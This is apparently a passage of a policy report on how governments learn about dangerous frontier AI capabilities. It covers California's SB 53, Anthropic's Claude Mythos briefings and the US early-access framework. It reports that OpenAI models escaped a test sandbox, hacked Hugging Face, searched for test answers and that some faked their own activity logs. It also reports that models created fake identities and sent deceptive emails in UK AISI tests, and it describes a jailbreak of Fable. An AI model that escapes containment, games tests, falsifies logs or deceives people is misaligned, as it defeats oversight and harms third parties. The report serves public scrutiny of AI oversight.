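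If the testers had found the ability a little earlier, on 10 January, the lab's March summary could have described it 66 days before release. The emergency office might then have had time to prepare the state's own networks, though it could not have made the lab do anything. But if the lab had chosen to report only in June and December, and the state had accepted that schedule as reasonable, the office would still have learned of the ability only after the release.

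Giving a few outside companies early access would require the lab to publish its public report sooner. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once any third party can use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A lab that let banks use the model in April to find flaws in their own systems would probably have to publish then, but it would not have to if it only let an outside firm test the model.

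If the lab never released the model, California officials would know much more about it than European officials would. They would keep receiving summaries as long as the lab kept assessing the risks of internal use. On the narrow reading of the AI Act, European officials would see the lab's general framework but no report on the model. They might not even get the compute notification, because a company that never markets a model could argue that the act's duties for model providers do not apply to it.

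### What neither office would hear

Both offices would miss some changes even if every lab filed on time. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February, with further training on its own data, new tools and new links to other systems. No single change looks important, so the company reports none of them. By March the model may be considerably more capable than the one it assessed. Staff may also have made several specialised versions and be developing each one separately. A model on sale changes less often, because customers want a stable product.

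Both laws also rely on what the company reports about its internal models, and neither sets up a routine independent check that the reports are true. An office could investigate further if it had grounds for suspicion, but outsiders have few such grounds when a model is used only inside the company.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but the act does not define that word. It is unclear whether a few dozen researchers using a model all day would count. California also keeps no register of the companies that must report to it. New York's RAISE Act, which copies SB 53's quarterly summaries, requires large developers to register and gives them 72 hours to report incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

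Kwon and Casper suggest several changes. California could ask for test data and methods along with the summaries, and set out what officials should do when a summary describes a serious ability. Companies could keep logs of changes to internal models for inspectors to read. Duties could begin once a company had used a certain amount of computation running a model internally. Companies would find it hard to avoid that trigger by calling the work research, but because it depends on how much a model is used, it could cover a harmless model with many users and miss a dangerous one with few.

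Most of these repairs need officials who can understand the reports they receive. California's emergency office is best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, and the AI reports it receives go through its cybersecurity centre. The office has begun to acquire some AI expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, mentions that one of Ziosi's co-authors has since gone to work at the office.

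### Reports by release date or by calendar

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that governments should avoid tying disclosure to model releases. Labs rush to release models. If a lab must finish a document before launch, managers will want it done on time whatever its quality, and safety researchers will drop more valuable work to finish it. The EU code's grace period for model reports may ease this pressure, but it gives labs only three more weeks.

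Greenblatt also thinks most of the danger comes from internal use. By the time a model is released, its developer has probably been running it for months, and someone could already have stolen it. A rule that applies at release comes too late to address those dangers, and it may encourage people inside companies to treat unreleased models as safe. Such a rule could also discourage a lab from releasing its best model, which would leave outsiders knowing even less.

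He would prefer a report every quarter, or within a fixed period after each release, such as a month. The quarterly report would include an unreleased model if it was clearly more capable than any model on sale and staff had used it for longer than a set period. Companies could wait a few months before disclosing the model, to avoid giving away their plans. The duty might apply only to models above a certain level of capability.

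Greenblatt also opposed starting the duty on the first day of internal use, at least until AI progress speeds up sharply. He thought it would make the rush worse, and that companies would fight hard against describing products they had not launched. The first day of internal use is also getting harder to identify as training and staff use overlap.

He concedes that regular reports have a serious weakness, because the danger can come before the disclosure. A report due on 31 March may describe a model that staff have used since January. Regular reporting works only if what a lab learned from its last model is a good guide to its next one. That requires fairly slow and steady progress, and safeguards with some margin to spare, ideally strong enough already for any model the lab has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months.

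Progress in 2026 makes that margin hard to maintain. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. A lab following Greenblatt's advice would need safeguards today that could handle models able to complete software tasks about three times as long as current models can. He expected this difficulty, and said that reports would have to become more frequent if AI began to automate AI research.

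The San Francisco example supports Greenblatt's case against relying on release dates, since the AI Office could wait five months for its first real information. It gives less support to quarterly reports as a way to learn about surprises, because the delay depended on when in the quarter the discovery was made, as it would have under the 2024 federal proposal. Greenblatt was also writing about transparency in general. Reports under SB 53 follow his preferred timetable but go to a few officials, so the outside researchers who might notice a weak assessment never see it.

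A government could require both scheduled reports and reports triggered by specific events. Quarterly reports suit slow changes, such as how widely staff use a model or how well the company monitors it. A sudden new ability should trigger its own report. Kwon and Casper suggest tying that trigger to test results, and a federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to report.

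### What California has received so far

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the state's confidential portal, which accepts both incident reports and internal-use summaries, but gives no filing numbers. The public doesn't know how many summaries labs have sent, which schedules they chose, or whether any official has acted on one. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reported. Her uncertainty may be due as much to the law's secrecy as to the companies' conduct, since legislators have no right to see the summaries.

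More is known about incident reports, because of an incident that OpenAI did not have to report. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models, including an unreleased one, had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters turned off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown flaw in an internal service, reached the internet and searched for the answers to the test. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Mission Local.

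A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the hack caused none of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

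It is unclear whether that exclusion applies here. It covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that some of the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer. The state could still reasonably say that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. But the company makes that judgement first, and if it decides that an incident did not increase the risk enough to require a report, officials may never hear of it.

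The quarterly summaries might have given some warning. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face. If it assessed that activity as a catastrophic risk, it had about three months to send the emergency office a summary of the assessment. Only OpenAI and the office can say whether it did. Even with prompt reporting, OpenAI could have reported only what it knew, and it did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it.

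Another dispute concerned the frameworks on which the summaries depend. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could argue about the framework because SB 53 makes companies publish them, but they could not challenge a summary in the same way because the summaries are confidential.

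*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". Ziosi is more hopeful and describes the law as a first step that relies on companies to manage their risks and on government bodies to verify what the companies say. Kwon and Casper find no independent means of verification in the act, and its text supports their reading for internal-use summaries. Ziosi also says that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

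The legislature does not appear to have amended the act in 2026, but OpenAI, which lobbied against the bill in 2025, has asked it to. In August the company proposed extending the law to models still in training or evaluation, which developers would have to monitor for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks the extra cost could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but accepts that the protections may be necessary. His concern would be more serious if California applied the new duties to small companies, since most of the current duties start at $500 million in revenue.

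OpenAI's proposal is also narrow. It covers incidents in which a model's conduct could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but apparently not a test showing that a model could carry out such an attack if the model made no attempt to do so.

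## Anthropic's briefings before it announced Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic warned US officials about Claude Mythos Preview before it announced the model on 7 April 2026. Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws without human help, and Anthropic's staff had been using it for six weeks. Officials had at least nine days' warning and possibly several weeks'. Nearly everything known about the briefings comes from Anthropic or from anonymous press sources.

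### From first use to announcement

Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of unusual ability during training, which worried Anthropic. For the first time, the company therefore spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

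It is less clear when the company recognised how good the model was at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, says that the company had used Mythos over "the past few weeks" to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and that many partner organisations had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic must therefore have known by some time in March, and it may have known before 24 February.

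The public first heard of the model by accident, when Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left descriptions of it in an unsecured data store. The company confirmed the model's existence, called it "a step change" and said early-access customers were testing it. A leaked draft blog post warned of coming models that could exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Three days after the leak, Axios reported that Anthropic was privately telling top government officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026.

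| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using the model | 42 |
| Unknown, probably March | Partner organisations start using it | "Several weeks" |
| Unknown, 29 March at the latest | Anthropic first briefs officials | At least 9 |
| 26 March | The leak reveals the model | 12 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and limits access to it | 0 |

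The 42 days between internal use and announcement are a little more than the month that Buck counted.

### Which officials heard, and how early

An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had briefed "senior officials across the U.S. government" on how the model could be used for attack and defence (*Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, 2026). The official named the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and CAISI, and said that bringing the government in early had been "a priority from the start".

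It is hard to establish how early Anthropic briefed officials. On 10 April, Fortune wrote, citing Axios, that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month before. But Axios published its report of the warnings on 29 March, only 12 days earlier, so Fortune may have been mistaken. An Anthropic official told The Hill that the briefings came before "external release". If that means the announcement, the statement doesn't show that officials heard more than nine days ahead. If it means the day the first partner got the model, they heard several weeks before the announcement.

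The difference matters because of the leak. Officials who heard in mid-March knew something the public did not, but those who first heard on 28 March could already have read the main point in Fortune, and the briefing would have given them only the details.

In addition to the briefings, unnamed "government organizations" were among the outside groups that tested the model for dangers including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Anthropic's system card. But Platformer reported on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had offered to help the US government evaluate Mythos, and that it was unclear whether the government was accepting. Both accounts could be true if the testers were British, or if an American agency had tested the model but did not want to discuss it.

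Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* mentions briefings in the United States and Britain, but not who attended them. The British reactions with known dates came after the announcement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, named Mythos as a cyber risk in a speech on 15 April, and a Bank group was arranging an emergency briefing for chief executives. It is not known whether Anthropic briefed other governments.

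It is also unknown whether Anthropic briefed Congress. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said after the announcement that he hoped industry would "accelerate and reprioritize patching". He could have said this after reading only the company's blog post, so it isn't evidence of what he knew beforehand.

### Briefing a government it was suing

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using its products, and the White House ordered every federal agency to phase them out. *Anthropic co-founder confirms the company briefed the Trump administration on Mythos* notes that OpenAI won the contract instead. Anthropic sued the department in March. Urbach (2026)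 reported that a judge had blocked the label by the time Anthropic announced Mythos, but that an appeals court ruled against the company the next day.

When the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, the company's staff were already using Mythos, which other parts of the government would soon want. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's negotiators had heard of the model.

Reuters reported on 13 April that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had called the company's quarrel with the Pentagon "a narrow contracting dispute" and said that the government "has to know about this stuff". Four days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive, met Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, then the president's chief of staff, at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute out of the meeting. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet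 to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

The Next Web thought a bargain might be taking shape, in which civilian agencies would get Mythos and the administration would withdraw or narrow the label. The administration did start looking for ways to let agencies use the model, but it kept defending the label in court. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes one set of officials phasing out Anthropic's models while another worked to spread them through the government.

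Mythos therefore gave Anthropic bargaining power when the company badly needed it, but this does not show that Anthropic held the briefings for that reason. Anthropic talked to the administration even though the lawsuit also gave it a motive to say as little as possible.

### How officials reacted

The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, from May, is the fullest early account. Vice President JD Vance held a call in April with the heads of the largest AI companies. He said models like Mythos could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants through attacks that local governments could not handle. A White House briefing on what the latest models could do had helped alarm him.

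The evidence that Anthropic's private warnings reached Vance and worked is suggestive but incomplete. The Journal does not say who gave the White House briefing, and it dates the call only to April. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Vance and Bessent questioned Amodei and other chief executives about the security of AI models on a call about a week before the announcement. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* lists among the participants all five executives whom the Journal names. These may well be the same call, in which case Vance was worried before the public announcement. But TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* places his call in the week when Bloomberg reported that unauthorised users had got into Mythos, probably later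 in the month.

On the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that many of the bankers were already in Washington for another meeting. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the Treasury meeting on television, so it is one of the few parts of this story that do not depend on unnamed sources.

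The best-known phrase about the episode appeared much later, in a second long report that the Journal published on 17 September. Hindustan Times also ran it, as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). In the report, one senior official described the episode as a "red flashing light" that led to days of urgent, round-the-clock calls. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) summarizes the Journal's reporting, so it should not count as a second source. According to Raw Story, the preview and staged rollout of Mythos set off the alarm. That describes the announcement better than the private briefings, so the quotation is weak evidence that advance notice alarmed anyone.

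Unlike some others in the administration, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, was not alarmed. He said that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that it was not one if everybody used the tools to strengthen their defences. In May he persuaded President Trump to drop a planned executive order on reviewing AI models. This angered Wiles and Bessent, who later got Trump to sign a weaker order.

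Those who did want to act disagreed about who was in charge. The White House had put Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, in charge of the response. Bessent thought he was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure, and the two argued over who was responsible for what, E&E News reported. Two weeks after the announcement, CISA still had no access to Mythos, though some other agencies were using it, according to Axios. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that technology leaders at federal agencies said in June that they had no clear direction on how to obtain the model or use it on their networks.

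*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes a hypothetical case in which CISA was able to repeat the lab's test. In 2026, Anthropic briefed CISA, but the agency did not have access to the model for at least two weeks after the announcement. Nobody had settled beforehand which office would do what, and with a few more weeks' notice, officials would probably have spent part of the time arguing about the same thing.

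### Time to patch

Anthropic's notice to software makers did the most direct good. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

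Anthropic had also been searching for flaws itself. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control. Anthropic reported these to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a description of the flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can check that it matches.

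By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). That is about 200 flaws for each of the roughly 50 original partners. Users are protected only once a flaw has been patched and they have installed the patch. The small-town water plants that worried Vance were not partners, and they benefit only when their suppliers issue patches and someone at the plant installs them.

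Forecasts of how much time defenders would gain differed. Clark expected other companies to have similar models within a few months, and Chinese models that anyone could download to match them a year or so after that, Fortune reported. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought downloadable models would catch up at finding flaws in about six months. The first rival came sooner than either date. By early May OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber, which the Journal described as having similar abilities. Anthropic's lead over other labs was therefore about a month, but OpenAI also limited access, so ordinary criminals had to wait longer. If Bloomberg was right that unauthorised users got into Mythos through an outside supplier, the limits on access did not fully work.

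Little of this patching depended on telling the government, since Anthropic could have reported flaws to software makers and signed up its partners anyway. The briefings mostly gave officials the chance to warn people whom Anthropic could not easily bring together. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought that the Treasury's meeting with the banks was "undoubtedly" a result of Anthropic's discussions with the government. The firm was inferring this from the timing, but the inference is reasonable, because Bessent would have struggled to organise such a meeting within hours of first hearing about the model. The meeting gave the banks no head start, because it took place on the day everyone else found out.

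### The company chose the terms

Anthropic decided when to brief officials, which ones to brief and what evidence to show them, much as OpenAI had with its own demonstrations. The date of the first briefing is still unclear, and no federal rule required anyone to record it. Some private companies were testing the model by 26 March, while the earliest report of a warning to government is from 29 March. Officials may have heard about the model before customers did, but nothing prevented Anthropic from telling customers first.

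Besides its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had commercial interests in the outcome. Once their free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens they sent to Mythos and $125 for every million it produced. Calling a model too dangerous to sell to the public is also powerful advertising, and Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, acknowledged that critics often treat such warnings as marketing. But these warnings seem to have been more than that. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux patched the reported flaws, which they were unlikely to do unless the flaws were real, and Stamos, who did not work for Anthropic, called the project "really necessary". An official who heard only the briefing would have had less evidence that the warnings were justified.

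Other critics worried more about power than about exaggeration. The journalist Kelsey Piper said that "a private company now has incredibly powerful zero-day exploits", meaning ways to attack software through flaws its makers don't know about. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, was struck by how much depended on "a handful of private actors who aren't accountable to the public". Some open-source developers thought Anthropic should have released the model to everyone, so that all defenders could use it, not just the ones the company had picked.

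Letting the government choose would create its own problems. American agencies are known to stockpile flaws for use against foreign networks. Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected a difficult conversation about this, because a flaw in an adversary's system may also exist in an American one. An intelligence agency that learned of thousands of new flaws might want some left unpatched. Once the administration was involved, it also tried to influence who got access. It asked Anthropic to hold off on giving Mythos to more organisations, reportedly because of a shortage of computing power, and the company replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

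No federal law required Anthropic to tell officials anything before the announcement. California's SB 53 may have required it to send a confidential risk summary by about the end of March, but only to the state's emergency office. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos from the public, according to a footnote in the system card. Platformer described the industry as "barely regulated at all", largely because the Trump administration wanted it that way. Since the government had declined to set terms for such briefings, it would be odd to blame Anthropic for setting its own.

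I think this defends Anthropic well but the arrangement poorly, because another lab with the same model could have told nobody in Washington and sold it the next morning without breaking federal law. OpenAI consulted the administration before previewing GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Clark promised to talk to officials about Anthropic's next models. These are encouraging signs, but such consultation depends on companies remaining willing and on someone in the government being there to listen. Wiles ran the White House's work on AI for about eight months, and her departure was among the staff upheavals that left a gap in AI and cyber policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*.

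A related defence is that Anthropic knew more than any official about what Mythos could do in March. That is certainly true, despite the doubts it admitted about its own tests, but Anthropic did not know which water plants were running old software or what foreign hackers had already found. Knowing the model best also does not make a company the right judge of whether Congress should hear about it. A law could let the lab write the technical description and still set the deadline and the list of recipients.

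## The US early-access framework and the models held back in 2026

In the four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Trump administration signed testing agreements with three more AI companies and set up a voluntary scheme that lets officials see powerful models up to 30 days early. The administration also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials now have more ways to learn about new models than in April. But the scheme's rules are secret, and the interventions in June gave companies reason to treat an early briefing as a request for permission.

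### The May testing agreements

CAISI announced on 5 May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the first such agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported.

The agreements also cover tests after release and allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes them as supporting information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can tell a lab about a weakness but apparently cannot make the lab fix it. The announcement gives no deadline for handing over a model and names no capability that would require a company to hand one over. The Congressional Research Service points out that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for telling the public about the tests.

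### What the June order provides

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that America was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", PBS reported. The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, set the limit at 30 days. BGR found only one other notable change, a consulting role for the Commerce Secretary.

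The order applies to "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify. According to the text in the Federal Register, officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model qualifies without being told the threshold.

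Under the order, companies would give the government access to a model up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted ...". These partners are the first outside users, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and they may have a model for weeks before the public does. News reports, such as *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), often describe the 30 days as running up to a model's release, which most readers would take to mean its release to the public. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that gave officials two days would still be following the order.

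Giving officials exclusive early access to a model can delay defenders. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. If officials had received it that day and kept it to themselves for 30 days, no partner could have started before 26 March. By 7 April, many partners had been using the model for several weeks to look for flaws to patch, so a full 30-day review would probably have delayed some of them.

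### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a different power to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A letter from the Commerce Department told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the letter came three days after the public release. Anthropic could not easily tell which of its customers were foreign, so it cut off all of them.

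Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the letter as an export-control directive. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter's justification as concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

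The letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model. But Anthropic had an interest in making this claim, and the government has not published its evidence.

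Officials had enough notice here, but they and Anthropic had no agreed way of deciding how serious a jailbreak had to be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic had worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers for weeks before the launch. They and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The narrower technique came to light later, apparently through a report from Amazon, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Early testing will always miss some jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said at the launch that it expected people to find more.

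Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

### Customer-by-customer access to GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The administration had earlier asked Anthropic not to give Mythos Preview to more organisations, but outsiders were already using that model by then.

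Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to a memo obtained by The Information. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* summarises The Information's report. The administration reportedly thought the delay would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could get the models. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, also describes customer-by-customer approval. The first group was around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

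On 26 June OpenAI announced the three versions of the model, Sol, Terra and Luna. It had shown the government "our plans and the models' capabilities" before the launch, though it didn't say how long before. The announcement says only that OpenAI had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, not that it waited for officials to approve each partner. The evidence for approval comes from the memo and unnamed sources. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post in which Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

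CAISI then tested the models further, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the administration's "green light", and general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had described its cooperation as voluntary, unlike what happened to Anthropic. But OpenAI also said, in a statement quoted by DW, that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

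### The August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary scheme with developers. On 3 August the White House said officials had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies reviewed the framework at the White House. Those present agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

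Almost everything else known about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models (those that outsiders can use only through the developer) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that it doesn't define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The framework might cover more models than the order's hacking threshold does, since a model that helped with biological weapons would be a national security risk, but nobody outside the process can check.

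During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. The officials involved would come from several offices rather than a single agency. Employees would have only limited access to the model, and Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which the laws in California and Europe hardly do. But the restriction would last at most 30 days and would probably start after employees had used the model for some time. It would also give the lab a reason to keep the review short, because its researchers would lose their best tool while officials had it.

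| Arrangement | Trigger | Timing | Recipient | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Not public | Before and after release | CAISI, sometimes with evaluators from other agencies | Test the model, suggest improvements |
| Order of 2 June | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | The federal government | Test the model, help choose its first outside users |
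| GPT-5.6 in practice | A planned launch | Unknown time before 26 June | White House offices and CAISI | Test the model, ask for a limited release, reportedly approve customers |
| August framework, as reported | A closed, state-of-the-art model with national security risks | Up to 30 days before release | Officials from several offices | Review the model; other uses not public |

The White House has resisted publishing the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether they could include foreign governments. One of the questions in De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) is what makes a model count as "covered."

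By 3 September Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, had sued federal agencies for records (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government quickly handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

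Officials have a fair reason to keep the test questions secret, since a lab that knew them could train its model to do well or badly. That reason doesn't apply to the definitions or the list of participating agencies, and the order requires classification only for the benchmarking process.

### What launch-ready testing does to the warning

At the August meetings, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early ones. This may affect how much warning the government gets more than the choice between 30 and 90 days does.

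The imaginary model from the opening section shows why. Its first surprising hacking score came in week 9. The lab confirmed the ability in week 15, announced the model and gave selected companies access in week 20, and released it to the public in week 28.

| When officials get the model | Week | Relative to the first surprising score | Relative to the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days before partners, as in the May draft | 7 | 2 weeks before | 13 weeks before |
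| As soon as the surprising score appears | 9 | The same week | 11 weeks before |
| 30 days before partners, as in the signed order | 16 | 7 weeks after | 4 weeks before |
| When a launch-ready version exists, a week before partners get it | 19 | 10 weeks after | 1 week before |
| 30 days before public release | 24 | 15 weeks after | 4 weeks after |

The fourth row assumes that engineers keep working on the model until a week before partners receive it, which seems realistic for a company in a hurry. A lab could finish earlier and leave the model idle for three weeks, but it would lose sales and perhaps its lead. If "launch" in the framework means the public release, as some press reports suggest, officials could first receive the model after news outlets have reported on it.

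But there are good reasons to want a finished model. An early snapshot may be much weaker than the final version, as UK AISI found with one model, so a reassuring result could be out of date by launch. Safeguards also come late in development, and officials cannot check how well they work until then. And CAISI may have too few testers to examine every model twice.

A lab could give officials a short report of test results in week 9 and the finished model later. The order leaves room for this because it lets companies ask whether a model "under development" meets the threshold. The report would not be enough for an evaluator, but agencies could use it to start looking for weak systems in week 9 instead of week 19. Nothing public shows whether the August framework calls for such a report.

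### Britain's place in the queue

UK AISI helped test Fable 5 before its launch in June. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

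British testing is voluntary, so the institute cannot insist on early access. If it has to wait for a 30-day American review, British officials could lose all the warning they would otherwise have had. British banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones, so the delay would also mean they start patching later.

The administration may have been worried about security, since a second copy of a model in another country gives thieves a second target. It may also want to know about a new hacking ability before other governments do. But the US also loses a second opinion, and the two institutes sometimes find different things. Nolan reported that in July, UK AISI found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive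 emails. A team running different tests might have missed this. A shared review under common security rules would keep the second opinion without giving up much secrecy.

### Has notice become licensing?

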